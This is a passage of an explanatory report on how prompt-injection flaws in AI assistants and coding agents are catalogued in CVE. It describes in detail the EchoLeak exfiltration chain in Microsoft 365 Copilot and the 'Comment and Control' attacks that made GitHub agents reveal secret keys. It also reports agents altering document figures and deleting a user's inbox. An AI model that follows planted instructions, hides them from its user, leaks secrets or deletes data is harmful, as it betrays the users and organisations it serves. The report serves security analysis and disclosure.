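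3. To avoid the need for a click, the researchers had Copilot present the address as the location of an image, because browsers load images automatically. The browser had a list of approved sites, though, and the attacker's server wasn't on it.
4. A Microsoft Teams service for previewing web pages was on the list, and it would fetch any address it received. The researchers routed the request through Teams, which passed the data on to the attacker's server.

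The email also told Copilot not to mention it, supposedly "for compliance". The user would have seen at most a broken image.

Only the failure of the first barrier involved the difficulty of telling instructions from data. The other three were familiar web security problems in a link filter, automatic image loading and a list of approved sites. Engineers can repair these without changing the model.

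"Zero-click" also needs qualification. In Reddy and Gujral's account, the victim has to ask Copilot something before it retrieves the email. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder and technology chief, told Goldman that Copilot scans emails in the background. If Reddy and Gujral are right, the victim takes part, but only by using Copilot normally.

### From discovery to public record

Aim's researchers spent about three months working out how Copilot functions and reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft reserved a CVE number on 9 April and tried a first fix that month, but found related problems in May. It then deployed a full fix on its own servers. Aim and Microsoft publicly disclosed the flaw on 11 June.

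Gruss said five months was very long for a repair of this kind. It took that long partly because Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain a new type of flaw to them. In the meantime, customers couldn't repair Copilot themselves, and without a public record they couldn't decide to switch it off.

Microsoft told Goldman that the flaw had not affected any customers. exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of Microsoft's advisory, marks the flaw as not exploited and gives transparency as the reason for the CVE record. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also treats the attack as controlled research and reports no known exploitation against customers.

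There is therefore no documented victim. The evidence for this comes mainly from Microsoft, which is in the best position to check. A company that examined its own network traffic might have seen only a request to a Teams address. However, the CVE record doesn't explain how Microsoft ruled out earlier attacks.

In EchoLeak, researchers showed that their attack worked on a product in use. Reddy and Gujral report no evidence that criminals used it. Their wording could easily lead someone to record it as a theft by mistake, because they call it the first "real-world" exploit of its type and write that someone had "weaponized" prompt injection to extract data from a production system.

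Copilot had a data leak of this general kind before EchoLeak. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an attack from February 2024 in which a phishing email caused Copilot to search the inbox and hide the results in a link. The user still had to click the link. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024, six months before Aim reported EchoLeak.

### Where Microsoft and the NVD disagree

The full record in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) contains two sets of CVSS ratings. Microsoft supplied the first on 11 June 2025. The NVD's staff added the second on 10 July, according to the change log in CVEfeed's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025).

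| Field | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | Network |
| Attack complexity | Low | Low |
| Privileges required | None | None |
| User interaction | None | None |
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality impact | High | High |
| Integrity impact | Low | None |
| Availability impact | None | None |
| Score | 9.3 (critical) | 7.5 (high) |
| Weakness label | CWE-77 at first, later CWE-74 | None of its own |

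Microsoft and the NVD's staff agree on six of the eight properties. If the NVD's staff had changed only scope to match Microsoft's rating, the score would have been 8.6, or 8.2 if they had changed only integrity. Both changes are necessary to reach the critical band, which starts at 9.0.

Scope depends on whether a flaw in one component lets an attacker reach something under a different security authority. The Copilot attack did this if the mailbox and file store are separate systems with their own access rules, but not if Microsoft 365 is a single system. Neither organisation explains its choice in the record. Microsoft may have rated integrity as low because the attacker could alter Copilot's answer, though that is a guess.

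Both rated user interaction as "none", so they evidently didn't count an ordinary question to Copilot as interaction.

The weakness labels are harder to use than the scores. Microsoft first used CWE-77, command injection. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, still shows that label. By February 2026 Microsoft had replaced it with CWE-74, a broader label for injection. The CWE catalogue has a more specific label for prompt injection, CWE-1427, which is one level below CWE-77 and two levels below CWE-74.

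CWE-74 is a defensible label for EchoLeak because it covers output that causes trouble in a later component, and Copilot's answer contained an address that the browser then loaded. But the label doesn't distinguish EchoLeak from thousands of flaws that have nothing to do with AI. The NVD's staff could have added CWE-1427 in July 2025, but they added only a score and a product identifier.

Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that CISA also changed its assessment. It first rated the technical impact as "partial", and the current record has "total". CISA rated exploitation as "none", although it has a separate value for a public proof of concept.

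Some fields in a CVE record are of little use for a hosted product. Microsoft correctly tagged the record as covering an exclusively hosted service, which Amazon failed to do for Kiro Web. But Microsoft entered only a dash for the affected version, while Amazon gave a range of dates, so a customer can't tell from Microsoft's record when Copilot became vulnerable.

The record also includes a score from EPSS, a model that estimates the chance that someone will observe attempts to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. On 16 November 2026, eighteen months after Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, the estimate was about 7 per cent, higher than for roughly 94 per cent of flaws.

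### The technique, the weakness and the flaw

People who ask whether prompt injection is a "vulnerability class" may mean any of several things.

In its guidance on defences, Microsoft (2025) distinguishes prompt injection, which is a technique, from its consequences, such as a data leak. A model can follow a planted instruction without causing harm, for example if the only effect is an odd sentence in a summary.

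The weakness, listed as CWE-1427, is the design mistake that makes the technique work in a product. Two contributors proposed an entry on prompt injection in 2023, and Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian made the main submission in June 2024. MITRE included it in version 4.16 of the CWE catalogue, after its AI working group had commented on the draft. The entry still has the status "Incomplete", and MITRE last revised its examples in October 2026.

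CWE-1427 applies when a product builds prompts from outside data in a way that means the model can't tell the user's input from the developer's instructions. By this definition, the mistake is in how the product builds the prompt. But the entry also lists training as a possible source of the weakness, if the model's developer doesn't prepare the model for malicious input. So the catalogue includes prompt injection as a type of weakness, but doesn't settle whether the application's developer or the model's developer is responsible.

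In EchoLeak, the vulnerability was the combination of failures that let Copilot send data to a stranger. The serious disagreement is about when a successful injection shows that a product has a vulnerability, and which product should get the CVE number.

Two other cases help test the answers. GitLab, a platform for managing software projects, published CVE-2024-3303 in February 2025, about ten months after reserving the number. An attacker could use prompt injection to obtain the contents of a private "issue", an entry in a project's list of bugs and tasks. This record does have the label CWE-1427 and appears in the CWE listing. GitLab scored it 6.4, with high attack complexity and both an account and user interaction required. Both linked reports are restricted, so outsiders can't see how the attack worked or what GitLab changed.

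In the other case, Microsoft declined to recognise any vulnerability. Around January 2026, an engineer named John Russell published four reports about Copilot. TecnetOne, a company that blogs about security, describes one as a direct and indirect prompt injection that revealed Copilot's system prompt, the hidden instructions from its developer. HackingPassion, a security blog, also describes a way to get around file upload restrictions by using a different text encoding, and a way to run commands in Copilot's sandbox, an isolated environment for running code. Microsoft closed the cases, saying they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities".

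### When an injection crosses a security boundary

On one view, a successful prompt injection belongs in CVE if it lets someone do what the product should prevent. CVE exists to record failures of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and it makes no difference to the victim whether the attacker used code or plain English. A CVE number also lets customers ask whether the problem still exists.

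EchoLeak easily meets this test because it allowed someone outside the company to get data that only an employee should see. GitLab's flaw does too, since it exposed the contents of a private issue to someone who had no right to see them. The two attacks probably differed a good deal in difficulty, but the severity score accounts for that.

Russell's reports are harder to judge. A leaked system prompt reveals Microsoft's instructions, and the published accounts describe no access to another customer's data. Microsoft's rules for Copilot bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws, exclude most prompt injections that have no security impact on anyone except the attacker. This is a sensible way to decide what to pay for, and it would explain why Microsoft refused the system prompt report. But a flaw outside the bounty rules could still be a vulnerability.

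The other two reports don't depend on the same argument. Whether a file filter blocks a forbidden file doesn't depend on what the model does. Running commands in a sandbox may be harmless if Microsoft intended users to run code there and the isolation held. If the commands reached anything outside the sandbox, Microsoft's reason for closing the case would be much weaker, but the accounts of Russell's reports don't establish that they did.

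Microsoft had dismissed system prompt leaks, but the security company VulnCheck assigned a CVE number to one in the REMS monitoring product. A count of such leaks therefore depends partly on which organisation decides what qualifies.

Another security company, Tenable, found two similar flaws in coding assistants. An attacker could put instructions in a file name, and the assistant Windsurf would follow them. Tenable gave the flaw a CVE number and the label CWE-1427. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* reports the same kind of attack on GitHub's assistant, but the vendor replied that it wasn't a security issue. It said that Workspace Trust, a feature that asks users whether they trust a project's files, should prevent the attack.

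That reply has some merit, since declaring a folder trustworthy may permit the assistant to act on what is in it. But people often trust a folder because they want to edit the code, and they don't expect the assistant to treat a file name as an instruction. The boundary test gives clear answers only when users and vendors agree on what the product guarantees.

### NVIDIA's case against CVE numbers for models

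NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a CVE number should go to the software that loads and runs a model, because the model itself is a file of numbers. If that software gives an attacker unlimited access, or acts on the model's output without checks, the flaw is in the software.

NVIDIA proposes asking two questions before giving a model a CVE number: did the model fail at its intended function in a way that broke a security property, and is the problem specific to this model, so that a number would help people identify and fix it? NVIDIA's answer to both is almost always no, because any model is vulnerable to some adversarial inputs. A separate record for every model would repeat this known fact without giving anyone a fix to install.

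The one exception is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a certain input triggers, which an attacker can plant by tampering with the training data. The backdoored file is a distinct object, and users would benefit from a name for it. Even here, NVIDIA thinks that checking where models and data come from is often a better remedy.

This argument works well for EchoLeak. Users could not have repaired the language model, but Microsoft stopped the attack by changing Copilot. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft began removing the unusual links and embedded images from outside content, and reportedly added options to keep external messages out of Copilot's input in some situations. The CVE record lists Microsoft 365 Copilot, as NVIDIA would recommend. GitLab's record likewise lists GitLab, along with the version customers should install.

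Russell's reports also concern an application, Copilot. Under NVIDIA's rule, any CVE number would go to Copilot, but the rule doesn't determine whether Copilot should have received one, so it doesn't support Microsoft's refusal.

NVIDIA's second question is harder to answer when models differ. Amazon's Kiro Web was vulnerable with certain models, and the Windsurf record specifies the SWE-1 model. Amazon and Tenable were right to name the application in their records, because it let a model's mistake become an action. But a company that runs the same application with another model needs to know whether the attack still works. A record could name the application as the affected product and list the models testers used in a separate field.

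The CVE program has little experience with flaws in models in any case. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) found only one CVE record about a flaw in a machine-learning model as of September 2022. An attacker could extract a copy of the spam-filtering model in Proofpoint's email protection product and use it to get past the filter. Even that record fits NVIDIA's rule fairly well, since Proofpoint could limit what its product revealed.

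### A lasting limit of language models

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a more pessimistic view in December 2025. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, argues that there may never be a complete fix. (The NCSC gives only the author's first name and initial.)

SQL injection is an old attack on websites that use databases. A badly written site pastes a visitor's text into a database command, so a visitor who types part of a command can change what the database does. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database treats the text as data, whatever it contains.

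Language models have no equivalent separation, because they predict each token (a word or part of a word) from all the text before it. Developers can train a model to prioritize their instructions, or put markers around outside text. Both make attacks harder, but the model still has to use the text itself to distinguish instructions it should follow from those it shouldn't, and an attacker can keep rewording the injected text.

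David C therefore describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that has powers an attacker lacks and uses them on the attacker's behalf. Developers can usually repair a conventional confused deputy, but they should assume that a language model will remain somewhat confusable and limit what the model can do. For example, an agent reading a stranger's email shouldn't have access to tools that the stranger couldn't use.

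NVIDIA also compares attacks on models to SQL injection, but draws almost the opposite lesson. In its comparison, the database works as designed, and the application is at fault for passing it unsafe queries. NVIDIA is right that application developers have to act, but the comparison makes their job sound easier than it is. SQL injection has a known fix, while developers who build on language models have only partial defences.

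Gruss, too, told Goldman that agents are vulnerable because they handle trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process". Copilot's later history is consistent with this:

- Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes a prompt injection in Copilot that became CVE-2026-24299.
- In June 2026, Underhill (2026), in *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, reported a flaw that allowed data theft with one click.
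- Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot’s ‘Word worm’ still works 144 days after disclosure*, described hidden text in a Word document that made Copilot alter figures in a report and copy the hidden text into the new file. Two fixes had failed to stop it.
- TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* covers CoSnitch, a chain of three flaws that Microsoft numbered CVE-2026-24301 and scored 8.8.
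- On 5 December 2026, Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, reported three more zero-click methods under the name ReLeak.

These are different attacks, and some may be due more to ordinary bugs than to the model. Many researchers study Copilot, so the attacks don't show that it is worse than its competitors. But fixing one route hasn't ended the problem, and the description of EchoLeak as "fully mitigated" in Microsoft's advisory could apply only to the reported attack.

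A permanent limit in the model still doesn't excuse a missing safeguard in the product. *Copirate 365* attributes the danger to the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Copilot has the first two by default, because people want it to read their email and files. Microsoft can use ordinary software to control the third, which is where three of EchoLeak's four steps took place.

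GitLab's case probably supports the same conclusion, but the reports are restricted, so this can't be checked. GitLab could close the route to private issues without making its model immune to planted instructions. In Russell's reports, the NCSC's reasoning supports Microsoft's position on the system prompt. If hidden instructions are always likely to leak, developers shouldn't put secrets in them, and each new way to extract the instructions matters little. The reasoning doesn't support Microsoft's position on the upload filter or the sandbox, because those safeguards don't depend on whether the model can be confused.

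The views are therefore more compatible than the argument over a "vulnerability class" suggests. Susceptibility to injected text belongs in a catalogue of weaknesses because it affects every product built on current language models. A CVE record is appropriate when injected text can breach a protection that users of a particular product rely on. People will still dispute borderline cases, especially when nobody has documented the protection.

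The Word worm is one such case. A user who asks Copilot to draw on a document hasn't agreed to let the document's author change the figures. This is a failure of integrity, and it seems a good candidate for a CVE record even though no data has to leave the company and it doesn't look like a conventional break-in.

### Why a search for CWE-1427 finds so few records

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, tried to count AI-related flaws without relying on weakness labels. The study, presented at the AISec workshop in October 2025, covers about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. Several AI agents sorted the records into three categories, using an "actor-critic" arrangement in which one agent proposes an answer and another criticises it.

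| Category | Share of records | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Not related to AI | 98.43% | 126,000 |
| AI supply chain | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Adversarial AI | 0.52% | 670 |

(The numbers in the last column follow from the rounded total and shares.)

The supply-chain category contains traditional flaws in software used to build or run AI. Adversarial AI covers attacks on the AI itself, which the system sorted further using a NIST classification. About two-thirds of the AI-related records were therefore ordinary software flaws in AI products, so a count of every CVE record that mentions AI would consist mostly of these. Maugeri also found that records with adversarial implications had become more common since 2024.

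The abstract gives no error rate for the classifier, and even a low one could distort the totals for categories this small. If the classifier wrongly labelled 0.25% of the ordinary records as adversarial, it would add about 315 false entries, nearly half of that category's total of 670. Any adversarial cases it missed would lower the total instead. The 670 is better treated as a rough indication of scale than as a count.

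Even so, it is about twenty times the 32 records that carried CWE-1427 in early December 2026. But adversarial AI also includes attacks such as poisoned training data and model theft, so missing prompt injections may not account for most of the gap. The two figures also cover different periods, and the 32 records include IBM's mislabelled operating-system flaw.

But counting by this label almost certainly produces an undercount. The label didn't exist before 2024, so CNAs couldn't have used it when they published earlier records. CNAs can also omit it, choose a broader one (as Microsoft did with EchoLeak), or treat indirect injection as a different weakness. NIST's staff now enrich too few records to fill many of these gaps.

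With so few records, individual vendors' publishing habits also visibly affect the count. Salesforce published three records with the label on 4 November 2025, for two of its coding tools. This doesn't mean that Salesforce had more prompt injections than Microsoft that year.

A search of the descriptions would find some of the missing records, but not EchoLeak, which Microsoft describes as "Ai command injection". Microsoft describes *CVE-2026-42824*, another leak in Copilot, only as "command injection". To find such records, a researcher would have to search for AI products by name and then read the material linked from each record. EchoLeak's record, for example, links to Aim's own account of the attack, which clearly identifies the technique.

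Maugeri similarly recommends fuller descriptions in CVE records and classifiers that also read the linked advisories. These changes would improve a count of prompt injections that already have CVE numbers, but they wouldn't add Russell's reports, because Microsoft closed them as non-vulnerabilities.

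## The "Comment and Control" flaws: three bounties and no advisories

A vendor can also accept a report about its agent, pay the researcher and still publish nothing. In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan described how text on GitHub, where developers store and discuss code, could make AI agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub reveal secret keys. Guan worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University and named the attack "Comment and Control".

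All three companies had confirmed the findings and paid for them. But when the story came out, none had assigned a CVE number or issued an advisory, which is a vendor's public notice about a flaw, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. (Microsoft owns GitHub.)

### How a comment could reveal a secret

The three agents work in GitHub Actions, a service that starts an automated job when something happens in a project, such as a new issue or a "pull request" (a proposal to change the code). The job runs on a temporary computer called a runner, which often holds secrets, such as the key used to access and pay for the AI model or a token that permits changes to the project.

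The agent reads the issue or pull request to find out what to do, and on a public project, a stranger can write either. If an attacker includes instructions in that text, the model may follow them. Because the agent has tools for running commands and posting comments, it can then look up a secret on the runner and post it on the project's page, where the attacker can read it.

| Agent | Where the attacker put the instructions | Bounty | Reported change |
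|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | The title of a pull request | $100 | Blocked one command and edited the documentation |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | The title and comments of an issue | $1,337 | Added warnings to the model's instructions |
| GitHub's Copilot Agent | A hidden comment in an issue | $500 | None |

SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports the bounties. The attacks on Anthropic's and Google's agents started automatically, while Copilot didn't act until someone assigned the issue to it. That is a weak safeguard, because the instructions were in an HTML comment, which the agent reads but a person viewing the issue in a browser doesn't see. The attack also got past all three layers of protection that GitHub had added around the running agent, including a network firewall.

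Guan attributes all three flaws to the same design, in which each agent processed untrusted text on a machine that also held secrets and powerful tools. For such jobs, Microsoft recommends a "Rule of Two", which allows an agent at most two of three things: untrusted input, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate with the outside. An agent that reviews strangers' code has to take untrusted input, so the developer has to remove one of the other two.

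### What the vendors fixed and what they told users

None of the reported fixes did that. Anthropic received Guan's report in October 2025 through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes. Anthropic asked whether the attack could also steal GitHub tokens, learned that it could, and in November raised the flaw's severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10. It then blocked `ps`, a command that lists running programs. Guan told SecurityWeek that the attack should still work in principle with different wording, though he hadn't tried to fully bypass the fix.

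Google added "guardrail prompts" to the agent's standing instructions but left its tools unchanged. GitHub first dismissed the report as a known issue that it could not reproduce. It paid Guan in March 2026 but classified the problem as a known architectural limitation.

GitHub's explanation is the only one that either news outlet reports. It explains why GitHub didn't treat the problem as a new flaw, but not why users shouldn't hear about it. Still, the explanation has some merit. The Next Web cites a January 2026 analysis of 78 studies in which every coding agent tested was vulnerable to prompt injection. NVIDIA's argument against a separate record for every model might therefore extend to products, although a product's developer decides which secrets and tools the agent can reach.

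Anthropic had rated the flaw as critical, so it can't have considered it trivial. It also had no blanket rule against CVE numbers for this kind of attack. Its Git MCP server, which connects AI models to code repositories, already had three CVE numbers for flaws that attackers could exploit through the repositories it processed.

Anthropic did add to the "security considerations" in its documentation. New users might have read them, but someone who had installed the tool in September had no particular reason to look again. A notice was most needed by the many developers who keep their automated jobs on one version of a tool so that an update can't break anything.

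### The CVE numbers that came later

In June 2026 both Claude Code and Gemini CLI received CVE numbers for flaws other than the ones Guan reported. These CVEs could be mistaken for late records of Guan's findings.

The first is CVE-2026-54316. Claude Code could fetch anything from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, without asking the user for permission, even files an attacker had uploaded. According to the CVE Program's *Claude Code* (2026), an attacker who got text into Claude Code's input could direct it to request particular files. Hugging Face counts each request as a download, so the attacker could encode stolen data in the download counts. The flaw was rated medium severity, with a score of 6.0, and affected versions from 0.2.54 until Anthropic fixed it in 2.1.163.

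Anthropic's advisory, which GitLab reproduces in its database, credits a HackerOne account named Novee with the report. According to the advisory, users with automatic updates have already received the fix, and those who update manually should install the latest version. The CVE record has three weakness labels, but none is for prompt injection, although the attack depends on injected text. A search for the prompt injection label would miss both this case and EchoLeak.

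The second record, CVE-2026-12537, covers a flaw in Gemini CLI and in the GitHub Action that Guan had attacked. A malicious settings file in a project could run commands on the runner before the agent's sandbox started. The CVE Program's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026) shows that Google Cloud assigned the number itself and gave the flaw the maximum score of 10. The record credits Elad Meged of Novee Security and Devansh Batham. Google labelled the weakness as improper input validation, a vague label that MITRE discourages, even though Google's own description is of a command injection.

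Google published an advisory on 24 April, two months before the CVE record. The copy in GitLab's *Gemini CLI* (2026) describes tighter rules on which folders the agent trusts and which tools it may use. Those rules may also have made Guan's attack harder, but only as a side effect of fixing a different problem.

A third flaw is much closer to Guan's. Microsoft's researchers found that Claude Code Action, another Anthropic tool for GitHub, hid secrets from the commands the agent ran but not from its tool for reading files. Text in an issue could make the agent read the key to Anthropic's models and disclose it in a slightly altered form that GitHub's filter for leaked keys didn't recognise. Microsoft reported this on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic blocked access to the relevant files in version 2.1.128 on 5 May. Microsoft's account gives the version number, so users can check their own, but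 no CVE number.

More findings followed at the Black Hat security conference in August. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* reports that a single malicious GitHub issue could let an attacker steal credentials or run code, and that all three vendors released mitigations. It says Anthropic assigned CVE-2026-54316. Anthropic wrote the advisory, but the CVE record names GitHub as the CNA, the organisation that issued the number.

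Red Hat's response shows how a CVE number can help customers. Red Hat sells OpenShift Dev Spaces, a product for writing software in a browser, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316* states that the product includes Claude Code 2.1.138, an affected version. Red Hat has deferred the fix and offers no workaround, but customers who know about the flaw can switch the component off or limit what it can read. Nobody had an equivalent way to trace Guan's flaws through other companies' products.

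No victims of Comment and Control are known. The Next Web writes that attackers are already exploiting vulnerabilities of this kind, but gives no example involving the three agents. Microsoft did see prompt injection attempts in public GitHub projects that use agents from several vendors. In one, the injected text got an agent to propose a change that would have put malicious code on a documentation website. That project was a copy of the real one, and Microsoft believes the attacker was using it for practice.

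### Who pays for a CVE record and who benefits

When a vendor publishes a CVE record for a flaw that a researcher reported privately and the vendor has just fixed, the vendor bears most of the burden. Its staff have to work out which versions were affected. Customers ask whether their data was stolen and whether they should replace their keys. Journalists may cover the story, and a customer who sues could use the record as evidence.

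Most of the benefit of an advisory goes to people other than the vendor. Users of old versions learn that they need to update, and companies like Red Hat can check their own products. Researchers get public credit and can see which flaws others have already found. Competitors can look for the same mistake in their own agents, and their salespeople can point out how many CVEs the vendor has. A vendor that publishes conscientiously may therefore look less secure than one that publishes nothing.

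Silence is also hard to detect. Until the researcher goes public, often only the researcher and the vendor know about the flaw.

The vendor often makes the decision too. Google and GitHub are both CNAs, so they have the right of first refusal on flaws in their own products. This is sensible because the vendor can see the code and knows which versions contain the flaw, but the vendor also has an interest in the outcome.

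After Guan made the flaws public, a supervising body could have overruled the vendors. Neither SecurityWeek nor The Next Web mentions anyone asking one to do so.

Anthropic's case is different, because it apparently wasn't a CNA at the time. In Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*, an official at the EU's cybersecurity agency described it in April 2026 as a potential CNA. MITRE could have assigned the flaw a CVE number at Guan's request if Anthropic wouldn't. So a vendor's power over its own case can't fully explain the missing records.

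There is also no direct evidence that any of the three companies kept quiet to protect its reputation. Google had the same incentives in June, when it gave its own product the worst possible score.

Vendors have two good arguments for publishing less. The first is that when a vendor fixes a hosted service, customers have nothing to install, and frequent notices that require no action may bury the ones that do. This argument applies best to Copilot Agent, which GitHub operates, and poorly to Anthropic's and Google's tools, because users choose which version of those to run. Even with a hosted agent, customers may still need to act, because a key that leaked in January will still work after a fix in March unless its owner replaces it.

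The second is that early publication helps attackers. This was a serious concern here because, as Microsoft points out, a public project's automation settings are public too. An attacker who read a detailed advisory could have searched for projects that used the affected agent, and the partial fixes might not have stopped the attack. That is a good reason to delay an advisory and leave out the exact wording of the attack, but it doesn't justify saying nothing for the five months between Anthropic's payment and Guan's publication. A short notice could have told users to remove secrets from any job in which an agent reads strangers' text, and an attacker would have learned little from it.

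### What vendors' disclosure policies cover

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied what AI vendors tell researchers who want to report a flaw. They compiled a list of 264 companies, after removing duplicates, from the research company Gartner's product lists in nine AI categories. They then looked for each company's reporting policy on its website, on bounty platforms and through web searches.

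They found no reporting channel at 96 of the 264 companies, or 36 per cent. Companies that provide AI models did best, with 8 per cent lacking a channel, compared with 68 per cent of those that sell platforms for data science and machine learning. Of all the companies, 40 per cent offered bounties.

Only 48 companies, or 18 per cent, mentioned AI-related flaws in their policies. The researchers divided the relevant text into 422 passages to sort by theme. Two of them independently sorted the same 100 passages and agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). One of them then sorted the rest. The table shows how often policies included or excluded some of the main types of problem.

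| Type of problem | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model ("model extraction") | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (getting a model to break its own rules) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Only 14 policies named prompt injection, and ten of them (71 per cent) explicitly accepted reports of it. Those ten companies are about 4 per cent of the sample. That figure is a minimum, because many other companies might accept a prompt injection that exposes private data under their ordinary rules, though their policies don't show whether they would.

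Vendors that excluded a problem usually gave one of a few reasons. Eight cited a lack of demonstrated impact, seven said the behaviour was expected, five said the result wasn't reproducible, and two thought a patch was impossible. GitHub similarly told Guan that the problem was known and that it couldn't reproduce it.

Piao and colleagues also used archived pages to trace 205 changes to these policies between 2018 and August 2025. Updates were rare until 2023, but at least twenty companies updated their policies in 2024. More than 57 per cent of the changes concerned which products or flaws were eligible. The researchers date the first acceptance of prompt injection to June 2020, in the policy of the software company Asana, which is surprising because the term only came into use in 2022.

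This progress is mostly in receiving reports, and much less in publishing them. Of the policies that mention AI, 88 per cent define what is in scope, compared with 49 per cent of the others. Guidelines on disclosure appear in 56 per cent of the policies that mention AI and 50 per cent of the others. The researchers put nine companies in their most supportive category, including Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Guan was therefore dealing with companies that have some of the best policies in the industry, and they did confirm his findings and pay him. The study does not measure how often an accepted report leads to a public record.

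### Hosted flaws at OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI is a CNA. Under its November 2025 policy (OpenAI, 2025), it generally assigns CVE numbers to flaws in software it distributes, but generally doesn't for "server-side issues", meaning flaws on its own computers. The flaw must also be exploitable and important. Misconfigurations, jailbreaks and hallucinations don't qualify. The policy covers only flaws that come to light outside OpenAI's standard internal security processes.

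Anthropic's and Google's tools would probably count as distributed software under these rules, so Guan's findings in them could have received CVE numbers. A vendor could still argue against a CVE number by calling the problem a misconfiguration, since the project's owner decides which secrets the job receives. Copilot Agent would probably count as server-side, so the flaw in it would not receive a CVE number.

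Microsoft has been more willing to assign CVEs to flaws in its cloud products, as it did for EchoLeak and, later, other leaks in Microsoft 365 Copilot. OpenAI's policy would generally rule out a CVE for the same flaw in ChatGPT. CVE counts for the two assistants therefore partly reflect publication policies, so a lower count for ChatGPT would be poor evidence that it is safer.

Microsoft isn't consistent either. Its subsidiary GitHub didn't assign a number to the Copilot Agent flaw, and Microsoft itself closed John Russell's reports about Copilot without assigning one. OpenAI's policy at least lets outsiders predict what will be missing from the record.

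### The CVE pilot for frontier AI companies

In April 2026 Lindsey Cerkovnik, who managed CISA's work on the CVE Program, said AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic "should be better represented" in the program. SecurityWeek reports that Cerkovnik has since joined Anthropic as head of vulnerability disclosure.

The programme has also designed a trial role for such companies, called "AI Researcher CNA", mainly in response to the number of flaws their models can find in other people's software. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets an initial period of six months, followed by a review. Participants must provide reproducible evidence, have a person validate each finding, add a weakness label, list the affected versions, and notify the software's supplier before they publish.

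The limits on assigning numbers matter most for cases like Guan's. A participant may not assign a number to a flaw in a product whose supplier is a CNA. If the supplier isn't a CNA, the participant must tell the supplier that it can choose any CNA, and may assign a number after 72 hours if nobody else has.

If a participating company's researchers found another way to make Gemini CLI reveal a key, Google would still decide whether to assign a CVE ID, because it is a CNA. If they found the flaw in a small startup's product, they could assign the ID themselves three days after contacting the startup. The pilot therefore weakens the veto of suppliers that aren't CNAs but doesn't limit the largest vendors' discretion. It also doesn't help independent researchers like Guan.

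One requirement does favour openness. Even a minor vulnerability should receive a CVE record once a participant publicly discloses it, provided it meets the programme's criteria. But for months there was no public disclosure of Comment and Control, so the requirement did not apply.

The pilot could even make the record more lopsided. AI companies would add many records about other suppliers' software, while the recording of flaws in their own hosted agents would still depend on policies like OpenAI's. A rise in the total would then reflect what AI can find more than how often agents fail.

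### One CVE number among eight incidents

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, compiles a quarterly round-up of AI incidents. Its report for early 2026 covers eight, and only one has a CVE number in the list that the website Claw Times published. This doesn't necessarily mean that vendors withheld CVE numbers for the other seven.

The list doesn't support that conclusion, because several of the eight were not flaws that a CVE record could describe:

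- Attackers used Anthropic's Claude to help them break into Mexican government agencies. SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains* reports that they also used ChatGPT. Claude and ChatGPT were the attackers' tools here, and the break-in needn't have involved a flaw in either.
- An agent in OpenClaw deleted the contents of a user's inbox, which can happen without any attacker.
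- An agent that Meta used internally exposed data because of a mistake in its permissions or configuration. Outsiders couldn't have installed a fix for it.

The other cases without a CVE number were a leak of Claude Code's source code that criminals used as bait for malware, a supply-chain attack involving the AI companies Mercor and LiteLLM, an abuse of privileges in Google's Vertex AI, and GrafanaGhost, an indirect prompt injection in the monitoring product Grafana. GrafanaGhost and the Vertex AI case are the most likely to have qualified for one. If so, the fair comparison is one record among about three eligible flaws, which is too few to generalize about vendors.

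The one number, CVE-2025-59528, belongs to a flaw in Flowise, a tool for building AI agents. The number dates from 2025, before attackers exploited the flaw in the period the round-up covers, so the incident itself didn't "receive" a CVE.

The editors chose the incidents in these round-ups to warn developers about particular dangers, so a proportion calculated from them mostly reflects what the editors found instructive. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) states that the first round-up, which covers 1 January to 11 April, isn't meant to be exhaustive, and its eight incidents don't include Comment and Control. Later editions don't form a series with it either. The second-quarter edition has six selected cases and starts on 1 April, so it overlaps with the first by eleven days. The OWASP GenAI Security Project describes the third-quarter edition as a selection too.

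## Replit's deleted database: an agent failure with no attacker

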